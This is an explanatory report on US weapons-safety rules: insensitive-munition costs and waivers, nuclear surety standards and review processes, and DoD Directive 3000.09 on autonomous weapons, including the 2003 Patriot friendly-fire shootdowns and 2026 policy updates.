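Testers then detonated one shell in a standard pallet of eight, with no barriers between the shells. Everyone expected the neighboring shells to detonate too, but three of the five fills passed. Testers hit two of these with a shaped-charge jet, and both passed. One also withstood a larger jet, comparable to a rocket-propelled grenade's, exploding rather than detonating. Fragments from the three fills did not differ significantly from those of TNT, so the shells would probably be about as lethal as before.

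The U.S. Army chose an explosive fill called IMX-101 in 2008 and finished testing it in 2010. It expected TNT supplies to be phased out eventually, according to its *Army approves safer explosive to replace TNT* (2010). IMX-101 cost $8 a pound in 2010 and TNT cost $6, according to a page by IMX-101's manufacturer, BAE Systems, that cites Time magazine. At those prices, a shell that holds 25 pounds costs $50 more to fill with IMX-101.

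TNT is still used in 155-millimeter shells, according to Breaking Defense's *Army inks 435 million deal for new TNT production facility* (2024). The United States had made no TNT of its own since 1986. As the war in Ukraine drove up demand, the Army set a goal of 100,000 shells a month, and Defense One's *Army expects to make more than a million artillery shells next year* (2025) put output at 40,000. At 100,000 shells a month, an extra $50 a shell would cost $60 million a year, and an extra $200 would cost $240 million. Both sums are rough because they rest on prices from 2010 or earlier.

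Compliance is cheaper when designers plan for it from the start. JASSM's designers used vents, a retaining ring that reacts to heat, and an explosive that is less sensitive than the Air Force's usual fill and produces a stronger blast. Hayles puts the cost at under 5 percent of the missile's development budget, not counting earlier laboratory work on the explosive. Modifying an existing munition can cost from a few hundred thousand dollars to tens of millions, and often brings only a partial improvement.

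The joint research program meant to make such changes cheaper was small. One Department of Defense budget line for it was about $13 million a year in the mid-2010s.

### Who grants exceptions now?

Control has since moved back toward the services. A March 2019 memorandum, which Di Stasio quotes, called insensitivity an important characteristic but made each service responsible for the specific requirements of its own weapons. The joint research program also changed its name and shifted from making particular weapons compliant to seeking better performance, range and lethality, with the earlier work on insensitivity available to reduce risk.

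In 2025 DoD decided to end the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, as Breaking Defense's *Pentagon terminating JCIDS process as part of larger acquisition reform memo* (2025) reported. The oversight council had used the system to validate military requirements, and the system's governing instruction also told the Joint Staff to handle waivers for insensitive munitions. The Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), dated November 7, directs the council to stop validating the services' requirement documents as far as the law permits and gives the Joint Staff 120 days to rescind the instructions.

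The order does not mention insensitive munitions. The 2001 law still requires safety where practicable, but it does not require anyone outside a service to review the exceptions. Each service therefore probably now decides for itself whether to buy a munition that fails the tests.

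## What does nuclear surety demand?

The rules for nuclear surety cover the warhead, the aircraft or missile that carries it, the tools and buildings that workers use, and the workers themselves, from the weapon's design until it is dismantled. By comparison, MIL-STD-1316 covers the fuze, and the insensitivity tests cover how a munition reacts to fire or attack.

The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense (DoD) both write these rules because each has the weapons for part of their lives. Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) designs, builds and dismantles warheads, and DoD has custody of them for most of the time in between. According to DoD's handbook, insiders talk of the "always/never rule," which requires that a nuclear weapon always work when the president authorizes its use and never detonate otherwise.

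Most of the rules are recent. The Department of Energy approved its main order, 452.1G, on August 5, 2026, along with new versions of several companion orders. DoD Instruction 3150.02 dates from December 2024, but the detailed manual that implements it is older.

### The standards

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), the formal title of Instruction 3150.02, contains four standards. DoD must take measures to prevent:

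- a nuclear yield from a weapon that has been in an accident or that a crew has jettisoned;
- deliberate arming, launch or release of a weapon without proper orders;
- inadvertent arming, launch or release, both in normal conditions and in credible accidents;
- unauthorized access or actions, "by physical or digital means," that could lead to the loss of a weapon or to its unauthorized arming, launch or release.

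The fourth standard used to call for "adequate security" and did not mention digital means. Deborah Rosenblum, a senior acquisition official, said in the Department of Defense (DoD) press release *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that the standards had not changed substantively since 1960. DoD relies more on digital technology as it replaces its Cold War systems, and an attacker might interfere with a weapon system's software without coming near a weapon. The new wording takes effect only when DoD and the services have revised the rules that implement it. The 2021 version of the manual has the old wording.

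Department of Energy Order 452.1G sets six standards. They rely on positive measures, which are design features or procedures that reliably interrupt a chain of events leading to an accident or unauthorized act. A positive measure can be a switch inside the weapon, a restraint on a truck or a written rule.

| | Applies to | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Work on nuclear explosives | A positive measure interrupts each credible scenario that leads to an unintended nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the main explosive charge |
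| 2 | Work on nuclear explosives | A second, independent measure interrupts the scenario if the first one fails |
| 3 | Work on nuclear explosives | Measures prevent unauthorized access, deliberate damage, misuse and theft |
| 4 | Work on nuclear explosives | Measures prevent malicious acts that could lead to deliberate unauthorized use |
| 5 | New and refurbished weapons | Design features prevent a nuclear detonation or violent reaction in an accident or after an unauthorized act |
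| 6 | New and refurbished weapons | Design features should prevent deliberate unauthorized use after a malicious act |

Work on nuclear explosives includes any activity in which a warhead's main charge and its fissile core are in the same place, even if they are unassembled. The sixth standard is the only one that uses "should" instead of "must," and its details are in a classified attachment.

Most of these standards depend on the word "prevent." DoD defines it as minimizing the possibility of an event. The Department of Energy concedes in Order 452.1G that the word implies an absolute assurance "that cannot be guaranteed," but still makes prevention a primary goal.

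### The numerical limits

Order 452.1G also sets three numerical limits for the design of new and refurbished warheads.

| Situation | Event | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal environments | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in a billion per warhead lifetime |
| Abnormal environments | Premature nuclear detonation | 1 in a million per credible accident or exposure |
| Something sets off the main charge at one point | Nuclear yield above 4 pounds of TNT | 1 in a million each time this happens |

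The first two limits apply until the weapon receives the inputs that operate its safety devices. A normal environment is one that a weapon must survive without losing reliability. The handbook's examples include temperatures from minus 180 to plus 155 degrees Fahrenheit, the force of a missile launch, and a two-inch drop inside a container. An abnormal environment, such as an aircraft crash, a lightning strike or a fire aboard ship, may ruin the weapon but must not cause a nuclear detonation.

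The different units affect where most of the permitted risk lies. If a stockpile has 5,000 warheads, all exactly at the limit, the chance that any of them detonates prematurely in normal conditions during its lifetime is about five in a million. Five serious accidents would add another five in a million, so one accident carries as much permitted risk as the normal lifetimes of 1,000 warheads.

The third limit applies if the main charge explodes anyway. In a warhead, this charge surrounds a fissile core, called the pit, and has to compress it evenly to produce a full nuclear explosion. A bullet or fragment might set off the charge at a single point, which would compress the pit unevenly. The explosion could still kill people nearby and scatter plutonium, but the nuclear part must almost never exceed the equivalent of 4 pounds of TNT, about a sixth of the filling of an M795 artillery shell.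 The warhead's design must ensure this without a separate safety device.

None of the three figures limits how often the main charge may explode. Any detonation of the warhead counts against a fuze's one-in-a-million limit, but an explosion of a nuclear warhead's charge in a crash would not count against its limits as long as there was no significant nuclear yield. The Department of Energy also requires designs that reduce the scattering of fissile material in accidents, but gives no figure for it.

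DoD and the Department of Energy negotiate the safety limits for each new weapon. DoD provides a document called the military characteristics, which specifies what the weapon must do, and Order 452.1G sets out the three limits as NNSA's position in negotiating that document. The *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) lists the same figures, so the departments have little to disagree about. According to the handbook, all American warheads meet the limits.

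DoD's manual defines the two limits on premature detonation more narrowly. They cover only detonations caused by malfunctioning components when the weapon receives no input signals other than specified ones, such as those for monitoring. The limits therefore exclude sabotage and launch systems that send real arming signals by mistake. DoD normally studies such dangers in separate analyses of unauthorized and inadvertent launch, which need not produce a numerical estimate.

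The limits loosen after launch, as they do for fuzes and probably for the same reason. The probability that a missile warhead detonates prematurely between launch and its final arming signal may be no more than one in 10,000. Once a bomb has received its pre-arming signal, the limit is one in 1,000 for a premature detonation that would endanger the aircraft. The limit is the same for a fuze arming early after it leaves the launch tube, though for the bomb it applies to a nuclear explosion. DoD treats the one-in-10,000 limit as a minimum requirement and may set stricter limits for a specific weapon.

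The limit for accidents also depends on what counts as credible. For each weapon, DoD describes the expected conditions in a document covering the weapon's path from the stockpile to the target. The manual warns that several abnormal conditions may occur together, in combinations that may not have been extensively tested. A crash followed by a fire and then a lightning strike could be harder on a warhead than any of the three alone.

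### Inside the warhead

Modern warheads meet the limits mainly by keeping stray electrical energy away from the parts that fire the detonators. According to the Department of Defense's handbook, designers enclose those parts in an exclusion region, behind a barrier that blocks lightning and power surges.

The weapon still has to work, so the barrier includes a switch called a strong link. This tough switch lets energy through only after it receives one particular pattern of long and short electrical pulses, called a unique signal. Any other pattern makes it lock in its safe position.

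Current requirements call for two independent strong links, usually with different signal patterns. One pattern represents human intent, and a person has to enter it because the weapon is not allowed to store it. The other represents the weapon's flight. A sensing system in the weapon often stores this pattern and supplies it only when the flight matches what designers expect. For a ballistic missile, that means rising through the atmosphere, leaving it and reentering.

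A conventional fuze also needs two independent conditions, but it responds to physical forces such as spin and acceleration. A unique signal is an artificial pattern that analysts have checked against naturally occurring signals. The handbook puts the chance that a natural source would operate a strong link at far less than one in a million. The electronic fuze that Fowler described lacked this protection, so a stray 28 volts could act as both of its arming signals.

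A hot enough fire melts or ruptures the exclusion region and makes the strong links fail too. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part that is necessary for detonation but fails at relatively low levels of heat or other stress.

Suppose a bomber crashes and burns. At first the barrier and the strong links hold, even if damaged wiring sends current to them. As the bomb heats up, the weak link fails and permanently disables the firing system. If the strong links fail later, any current that gets through can't fire the weapon. Because the weak link must fail first, it should sit beside the strong link, where both get equally hot. If the fire reached the strong link much earlier, the order might reverse. The weak link must also survive decades of ordinary handling, or the weapon would be unreliable.

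Other features reduce the damage if something goes wrong. Some warheads use an insensitive high explosive that is very hard to set off by accident, and some have a pit with a shell that can hold molten plutonium while crews put out a fire. Not every warhead has every feature, because designers trade safety against performance.

### Two measures for every scenario

Strong links protect a complete weapon. When workers assemble a warhead or take one apart, some of its built-in protection may be missing, and the building, the tools and the procedures have to make up for it. The Department of Energy's first two standards matter most during this work.

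Under Order 452.1G, analysts trace each credible sequence of events from an initial cause, such as a human error or a broken tool, to a nuclear detonation or the spread of radioactive material. At least two independent positive measures must be able to stop each sequence. For example, if a fault in a tester caused a surge just as a technician connected it to a warhead, a limiter in the tester could be the first measure and an electrical barrier in the warhead the second. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), the companion order for such work, requires such testers to have safety features that are independent of the warhead's own.

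Several safeguards can count as one measure. An alarm doesn't stop an accident unless somebody responds to it, so the alarm and the worker who responds are a single measure, and the scenario still needs another. Ideally, the first measure acts as early in the accident sequence as practical and the second as late as possible. The department treats two measures as the minimum and wants more where practical.

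The fuze standard also relies on two independent features, but fuze designers assign each a failure rate and multiply the rates. For work on nuclear explosives, the Department of Energy sets no failure rate for a positive measure. Instead, reviewers judge whether each measure would effectively interrupt the scenario and whether the two are independent. This avoids false precision, but the result depends heavily on the reviewers' judgment.

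In nuclear surety, as in MIL-STD-882E, eliminating a hazard is better than engineering around it, and procedures are the last choice. Among engineered measures, the Department of Energy prefers passive ones, which work without anything having to operate, to active ones.

All three types appear in the rules for the rooms where people work on warheads. Supervisors must keep out unapproved movable equipment, which removes any hazard it might bring. Tools must leave the warhead safe if they break, and equipment that applies energy to the warhead must have features that limit the energy to a known safe level. Workers follow approved written procedures, which must identify good stopping points.

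No operation may start until reviewers have evaluated it and managers have resolved any finding that it fails one of the two standards. If officials learn that a warhead no longer meets the third numerical limit, one-point safety, the plant must safely stop all work on it and all transport of it. The contractors who run the plants may also refuse work they judge unsafe.

### Control over who can use the weapon

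A conventional fuze arms no matter who fires the gun, so a stolen shell still works. With use control, designers try to make a nuclear weapon useless to a thief or a rogue crew.

The best-known device is the permissive action link, which prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Crews of land-based missiles and missile submarines also need a code from outside before they can launch, and bomber crews need one before they can use their nuclear weapons. Some warheads have a system for disabling essential parts without an explosion. Others can sense tampering and destroy critical parts automatically. According to the handbook, not every weapon has all these features.

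Delaying a thief can be enough if it gives security forces time to recover the weapon. The required delay times are classified. The department's research goal is technology that would make unauthorized use impossible without remanufacturing the weapon.

An enemy might also want a weapon to fail. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026) therefore covers "denial of authorized use," which includes tampering that only makes officials believe a weapon is not working. NNSA and its contractors must keep parts with malicious content out of the supply chain, secure software and designs, and look for evidence that someone has subverted a weapon, its components or its codes. MIL-STD-1316 is about accidents, so a fuze designer has no comparable duty to look for sabotage in the supply chain.

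Safety and control can conflict. For example, a device that destroys parts of a warhead might also create a hazard. The Department of Energy requires its safety reviewers to check whether use-control measures harm safety, and managers must document how they resolve conflicts.

Both departments also restrict knowledge of the weapons' weak points. The Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) sets rules for Sigma 14 information, which covers vulnerabilities to deliberate unauthorized detonation, including ways to bypass the controls, and Sigma 15 information, which covers how the controls work. Under Instruction 3150.02, nobody with access to Sigma 14 information may serve on a two-person team that has access to a nuclear weapon, so the people who know best how to defeat the controls do not handle the weapons. Because of this secrecy, only people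 with the right clearances can check much of the evidence on use control.

### Screening and the two-person rule

Fuze designers guard against human error, and nuclear rules also guard against a trained and trusted worker turning malicious, falling ill or becoming unreliable. Only people in a reliability program may approach nuclear weapons without an escort. To join, a candidate needs a security clearance and goes through a background investigation, a medical evaluation, a review of personnel records, a check of qualifications and an interview. Officials keep evaluating members and remove anyone who no longer meets the standard.

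Even screened workers may not be alone with a weapon. At least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone has access to it. Each must know the task well enough to notice when the other does something wrong, so a guard who did not understand the work would not qualify as the second person.

The Department of Energy has a stricter version of the two-person rule for vulnerable stages, such as when a warhead's conventional high explosive is exposed. No one may be alone within about six feet of it, and both members of the team must watch every step. Someone reads each instruction aloud, the workers carry it out, and they record that it is complete before going on. If the two workers can't both move away during the reading, a third person must read the instructions.

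### Who reviews the weapons

A military department convenes a Nuclear Weapon System Safety Group to study each nuclear weapon system. Under the Department of Defense's manual, members come from the military departments, US Strategic Command, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Department of Energy. They generally hold at least the rank of lieutenant colonel or a civilian equivalent, and they cannot be directly responsible for designing, developing or producing the system they study.

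The first study takes place before full-scale engineering, when changes are still fairly cheap. Another takes place before the weapon enters service, a third in the second year after officials first approve its safety rules, and later ones at least every five years. Members watch crews at work, usually with training weapons, and read accident records and technical analyses. They then decide whether the system meets the four standards and draft the safety rules for operating it.

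Every member signs the report, and after that nobody may change it except to correct administrative errors. Members who disagree sign a minority opinion, which appears in the same format as the main findings. The military department must approve or reject each recommendation, including the minority's, and give its reasons.

The group only advises. The military department chooses the group's chair and decides what to do with its recommendations, and the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment approves the safety rules. But those rules must be in effect before a service can take custody of the weapon. The Army's fuze board has less leverage, because a senior official can let a program move to its next phase without the board's certificate.

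The Department of Energy provides another check. In 1983, the secretaries of defense and energy signed an agreement that both departments would judge the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons. Under the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of War* (2026), NNSA supplies a voting member of each study group and decides whether to formally concur with the safety rules DoD proposes. Disputes the two agencies can't settle go to the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body, or to its safety committee.

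Under the manual, DoD must resolve critical comments from the Joint Staff or the Defense Threat Reduction Agency before it seeks approval of the rules, but it only has to consider NNSA's, so NNSA does not quite have a veto. Escalation to the council gives NNSA's objections their weight.

NNSA's member is also now subject to fewer rules on independence. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Weapon Surety Interface with the Department of Defense* (2009) excluded anyone who had ever been responsible for the weapon under review, and barred the member from defending the weapon or promoting special interests. It also set out how NNSA could seek a field review of its own. The 2026 order that replaced it omits these provisions. DoD's manual still excludes people with direct responsibility for the system, but it does not mention past responsibility.

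The Department of Energy has its own study groups for work at its plants. The Chief of Defense Nuclear Safety, who does not run that work, oversees how NNSA's staff carry out the safety rules. NNSA's managers receive recommendations every year and must reply within 90 days with a plan or a reason for doing nothing.

Staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency, have monitored work on nuclear explosives at the Pantex Plant in Texas. According to HSToday's *DOE and Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board Should Together Strengthen Oversight*, which summarizes a report by congressional auditors, parts of a 2018 Department of Energy order on dealings with the board were inconsistent with the law, and some of its limits on the board's access to information had no legal basis. The department replaced the order in 2020.

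### Exceptions

Nuclear rules have exceptions too. If an operation lacks the second independent measure but achieves adequate safety by other means, the Under Secretary for Nuclear Security must approve it before it starts or continues. Order 452.1G has no such provision for the first measure, but its general exemption process can be used for any requirement. NNSA's deputy administrator for defense programs decides on those exemptions, with the agreement of the department's central authority on nuclear safety.

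Even a missing backup safeguard therefore goes to an under secretary for a decision, whereas a literal reading of the MIL-STD-882E grid could let a program manager accept the risk of a nuclear accident.

DoD can also keep a weapon in service when it fails a surety standard. The study group may propose ways to bring the system into compliance, recommend that operations stop, or draft rules that allow operations to continue "with an identified vulnerability." It must describe the accident or other conditions behind the failure and justify any limits it places on operations. DoD defines safety as protection within the constraints of operational effectiveness, time and cost, in language close to that of its general method.

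A military department may request a waiver of a safety rule. The waiver lasts until the next safety review, which can be up to five years away. When there is no time for the full process, the under secretary of defense can approve interim rules that last up to six months, and NNSA gets 14 days to look at them. Under interim rules, a service may store, maintain and transport the weapons but may not use them in exercises. It can ask for an extension if the full review is not finished in time.

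In an emergency, crews may depart from the safety rules, and on some systems they may jettison a weapon. They still may not use a weapon without a valid, authenticated order, and American forces must keep custody of it until an order permits them to hand it to an ally.

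## What does DoD Directive 3000.09 demand of autonomous weapons?

Fuze limits and nuclear surety mostly concern weapons that go off when they should not. An autonomous weapon can also fail while every part works. For example, it might hit a friendly aircraft even though its fuze armed at the right moment and its warhead detonated as designed. The Department of Defense sets rules for this danger in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on January 25, 2023, and replaced a 2012 version.

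### Which weapons it covers

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It applies from design to use in combat, and to both lethal and non-lethal force. It does not cover cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers to the target, mines or unexploded ordnance.

A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself counts as autonomous even if a person is watching and can stop it. DoD calls this kind "operator-supervised." A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, though it may find, track and rank candidates, choose when to fire and home in on the target.

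The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on how specific the operator's choice is. An operator who sends a missile against one particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a target, but DoD does not accept a type of target as a selection, so a missile sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous. A homing missile that locks on after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew relies on tactics that make the chosen targets the only ones likely to be in view when its seeker turns on.

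DoD defines failure more broadly than the fuze standard does. The causes it lists include human error, software bugs, jamming, decoys, supply chain tampering and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. DoD wants to avoid unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

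The directive is meant to minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It defines minimizing as reducing them "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives," not as reaching the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. A fuze designer can usually make a broken fuze safe by letting it become a dud, but an air-defense weapon that holds fire whenever the target is uncertain may let a missile through to the people it protects.

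### What a weapon must show

The directive's best-known requirement is that autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." DoD does not define "appropriate," and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes the lack of a clear definition. The directive permits weapons that, once activated, engage targets without further human intervention, so the phrase cannot mean that a person must approve every shot. Commanders may instead exercise judgment earlier, when they decide where, when and against what to activate the weapon.

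The directive requires a weapon, once activated, to complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from the operator. For example, a drone sent to attack radars in one valley for an hour should not go on to search the next valley.

The Department of Defense also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand. Operators must be able to see the system's status, know which actions they will perform and which the system will perform, and have clear procedures for turning functions on and off. The services must certify that operators have received this training.

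Programs must verify that the hardware and software were built to specification and validate that they suit their purpose. Testing must then show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries" who take practicable countermeasures. Testers must also analyze unanticipated emergent behavior. These rules apply whatever purchasing route a program uses, so they also cover rapid prototypes that go into service.

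After the first operational trials, any change to the weapon must go through verification and testing to make sure it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers look for new operating states, and DoD's director of operational testing can order more tests of each one. If a change affects how the system moves from one state to another, the whole system may need testing again. Programs must also monitor the weapon's surroundings for changes that call for new tests, even if the weapon itself has not changed.

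For systems that use AI, testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. Before fielding, a program must show that it can correct unintended behavior in time. This requirement can conflict with the rule on retesting, because an urgent correction is also a change that needs testing. The directive does not state how much testing a quick fix needs.

### Who must approve it

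Unless a weapon is exempt, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding.

| Stage | Who must approve | What they verify |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for research and engineering, and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design allows human judgment, keeps engagements within limits, accounts for risks to non-targets and minimizes failures; test plans exist; lawyers have done a preliminary review |
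| Before fielding | Under secretary for policy, under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Demonstrations support the claims about human judgment; safety and security features are in place; tests have assessed performance; training and monitoring exist; lawyers have done a full review |

Under DoD's general method, a program manager can accept a Medium risk, so this review is much more senior. The decision-makers are policy and acquisition leaders and a senior military officer, whereas the Army's fuze board is made up of technical specialists. A working group supports them and can tell a program whether it needs a review. It includes representatives from the testing, legal and AI offices and the Joint Staff.

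An approval covers only the system that the officials reviewed. If a new version differs substantially in its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, it may need both reviews again.

Four kinds of weapon do not need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles and ships, against sudden or massed attacks by engaging materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people;
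- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels against materiel targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel targets.

The rules on design and testing still apply to exempt weapons, and DoD wants programs to document why each one is exempt. Commanders may not use an exempt weapon outside its category without specific approval.

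In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver does not cover the testing requirements. The directive sets no expiry date for it, whereas interim safety rules for a nuclear weapon last six months at most.

### No numerical limit

The directive sets no maximum rate of unintended engagements. It requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" and systems to be "sufficiently robust." Before development, reviewers check that the planned testing will meet a standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement, so the assurance is graded, but only qualitatively. Programs must also follow MIL-STD-882E, whose risk matrix sorts hazards by risk level but sets no limit on them.

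DoD Directive 3000.09 makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the establishment of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but it gives neither the thresholds nor a deadline for setting them.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot's record shows that such a threshold is hard to write. The Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. It can engage targets automatically or wait for its crew to approve. On March 23, 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot.

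Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the Patriot had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad. The Tornado did not respond to the battery's identification query, and the Patriot's crew, who thought they were under attack, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. In the Hornet's case, the system mistook it for a ballistic missile.

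A task force of the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises DoD, reported in 2005 that the Patriot system operated largely automatically and that crews had learned to trust its software. It also found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that batteries lacked a good shared picture of the airspace. A crew that accepts the software's label is not an independent safeguard against a wrong label. For the same reason, the Department of Energy counts an alarm and the worker who responds to it as one positive measure.

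The task force counted nine enemy ballistic missiles that Patriots engaged and about 41,000 coalition flights. It estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft. Dividing the two shootdowns by each of these figures gives very different failure rates.

| What the rate counts | Total | Rate of friendly shootdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Targets engaged: nine missiles and two friendly aircraft | 11 | About 1 in 6 |
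| Coalition flights | About 41,000 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| Possible observations of friendly aircraft, if there were two million | 2,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

By the last measure, the Patriot would have matched the one-in-a-million figure for a fuze. By the first, about one target in six was friendly. That rate depends heavily on the enemy. If Iraq had fired 200 missiles at the defended areas and the Patriots had made the same two mistakes, it would have been about 1 in 100. The second measure treats every flight as equally exposed, though many probably never came near a Patriot.

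A useful limit would therefore have needed a unit, such as friendly aircraft crossing a defended zone. It would also have needed to specify conditions such as the number of batteries, the density of friendly traffic, the reliability of identification equipment and the kinds of enemy missile the crews expected. A second limit, on missed targets, would have been necessary because a battery could meet the first by never firing.

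The senior review might not have caught the problem that led Patriot systems to misidentify aircraft as missiles in 2003. A Patriot whose crew chooses every target is semi-autonomous and therefore exempt. One that automatically defends troops against incoming missiles under supervision would probably fall under the exemption for defensive weapons. Both exemptions depend on how DoD intends to use a weapon, and the crews in 2003 intended to shoot down missiles.

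### Why is there no figure?

One explanation is that the error rate depends on both the weapon and its surroundings. A shell's fuze undergoes much the same forces in every shot, so engineers can describe its conditions in advance. But a weapon that recognizes tanks well in open desert may do worse in a village full of trucks and farm machinery, and worse still if the enemy has built decoys. The directive's rules fit this explanation, since a substantial change in terrain, targets or expected countermeasures can trigger a new review.

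DoD also tends not to set figures for other failures that an opponent can cause, such as sabotage of a nuclear weapon. An enemy who learns how a weapon picks its targets can make the error rate from past tests useless for predicting its performance.

Even though conditions vary, DoD could set a numerical limit for a specified mission with specified traffic and decoys, much as nuclear weapons have separate limits for normal conditions and for accidents. That limit would not cover other missions, but a substantially different mission already needs its own approval.

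The other explanation is that DoD wrote the directive to organize approvals. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, told reporters in January 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" but "lays out requirements" (Breaking Defense, 2023). He called the revision "not a major policy change." The directive grew from 15 pages to 24, mostly through the addition of ethical principles, a decision flowchart and material on the new working group, and Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Lawfare, an online publication on national security law, likewise said the main gain was clarifying which systems need more bureaucratic scrutiny.

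The nuclear rules are divided in a similar way. DoD Instruction 3150.02 contains no numerical limits for warheads, but the manual that implements it does.

The approval-process explanation better explains why this document gives no figure, especially since DoD assigned the thresholds to another office. The dependence on conditions explains why that office would struggle to set one figure for all autonomous weapons, and why any thresholds would probably have to be mission-specific. Neither explanation shows that DoD considered a numerical limit and rejected it.

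### The 2026 order to update the directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered a new version of the directive in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He gave the secretary of defense 90 days, until September 3, to issue the update and required annual reviews after that. The update must fit the memorandum's wider policy that national security agencies adopt AI faster by "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment."

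The same policy still requires agencies to test and evaluate the AI they adopt and to make sure that it is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed." A weapon that chooses its own targets could meet this definition. The memorandum sets no maximum failure rate, but it orders defense and intelligence officials to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. These methods could supply some of the measurements that such a limit would need.

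A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). Gallego warned that an update that significantly reduced safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded weapons to cause such an incident, so that an ally would restrict American access to its bases or airspace. He questioned whether 90 days was long enough for adequate analysis and asked for answers to six questions by June 26, one of which was how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from AI systems that only recommend targets.

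Others argued about the directive's definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, called for an update instead. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research group, proposed a larger change in *Defining Autonomy*. It wants DoD to treat the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The directive currently covers only weapon systems, and it classes a weapon as semi-autonomous when its software only suggests targets to an operator. The Patriot case supports paying more attention to such software, because the crew that fired at the Tornado was acting on a classification made by software.

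Searches in December 2026 found no published update to the directive. DoD has meanwhile gone ahead with plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would unite its drone efforts. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo that came two months after Hegseth proposed the command. The command is meant to begin operating by October 1, 2027.

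### The 2027 defense bill

Congress could limit how far DoD can loosen its own rules. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on June 10, five days after the president's memorandum. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would write the directive's review process into law, so DoD could no longer drop the reviews by rewriting the directive. The committee also urged DoD to "maximize uses" of the technology.

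The draft is more specific about human judgment than the directive. Human operators would have to be able to supervise the systems and intervene in or end an engagement. The systems would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and would have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. A provision from Senator Mark Kelly, also an Arizona Democrat, would preserve human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

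The draft largely repeats the directive's reliability requirements. Weapons would have to work as expected against adaptive adversaries and be "sufficiently robust to minimize failures." DoD's director of operational testing would have to ensure this, although the department's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The committee would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses matter because shootdowns are too rare to reveal much by themselves. The Patriot figures suggest that the repository would also need to record how often each system engaged targets and how often it encountered friendly forces, so that analysts could calculate incident rates.

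The draft would flatly prohibit using autonomy or AI for one decision, the "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon." The ban would not extend to choosing nuclear targets, as Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

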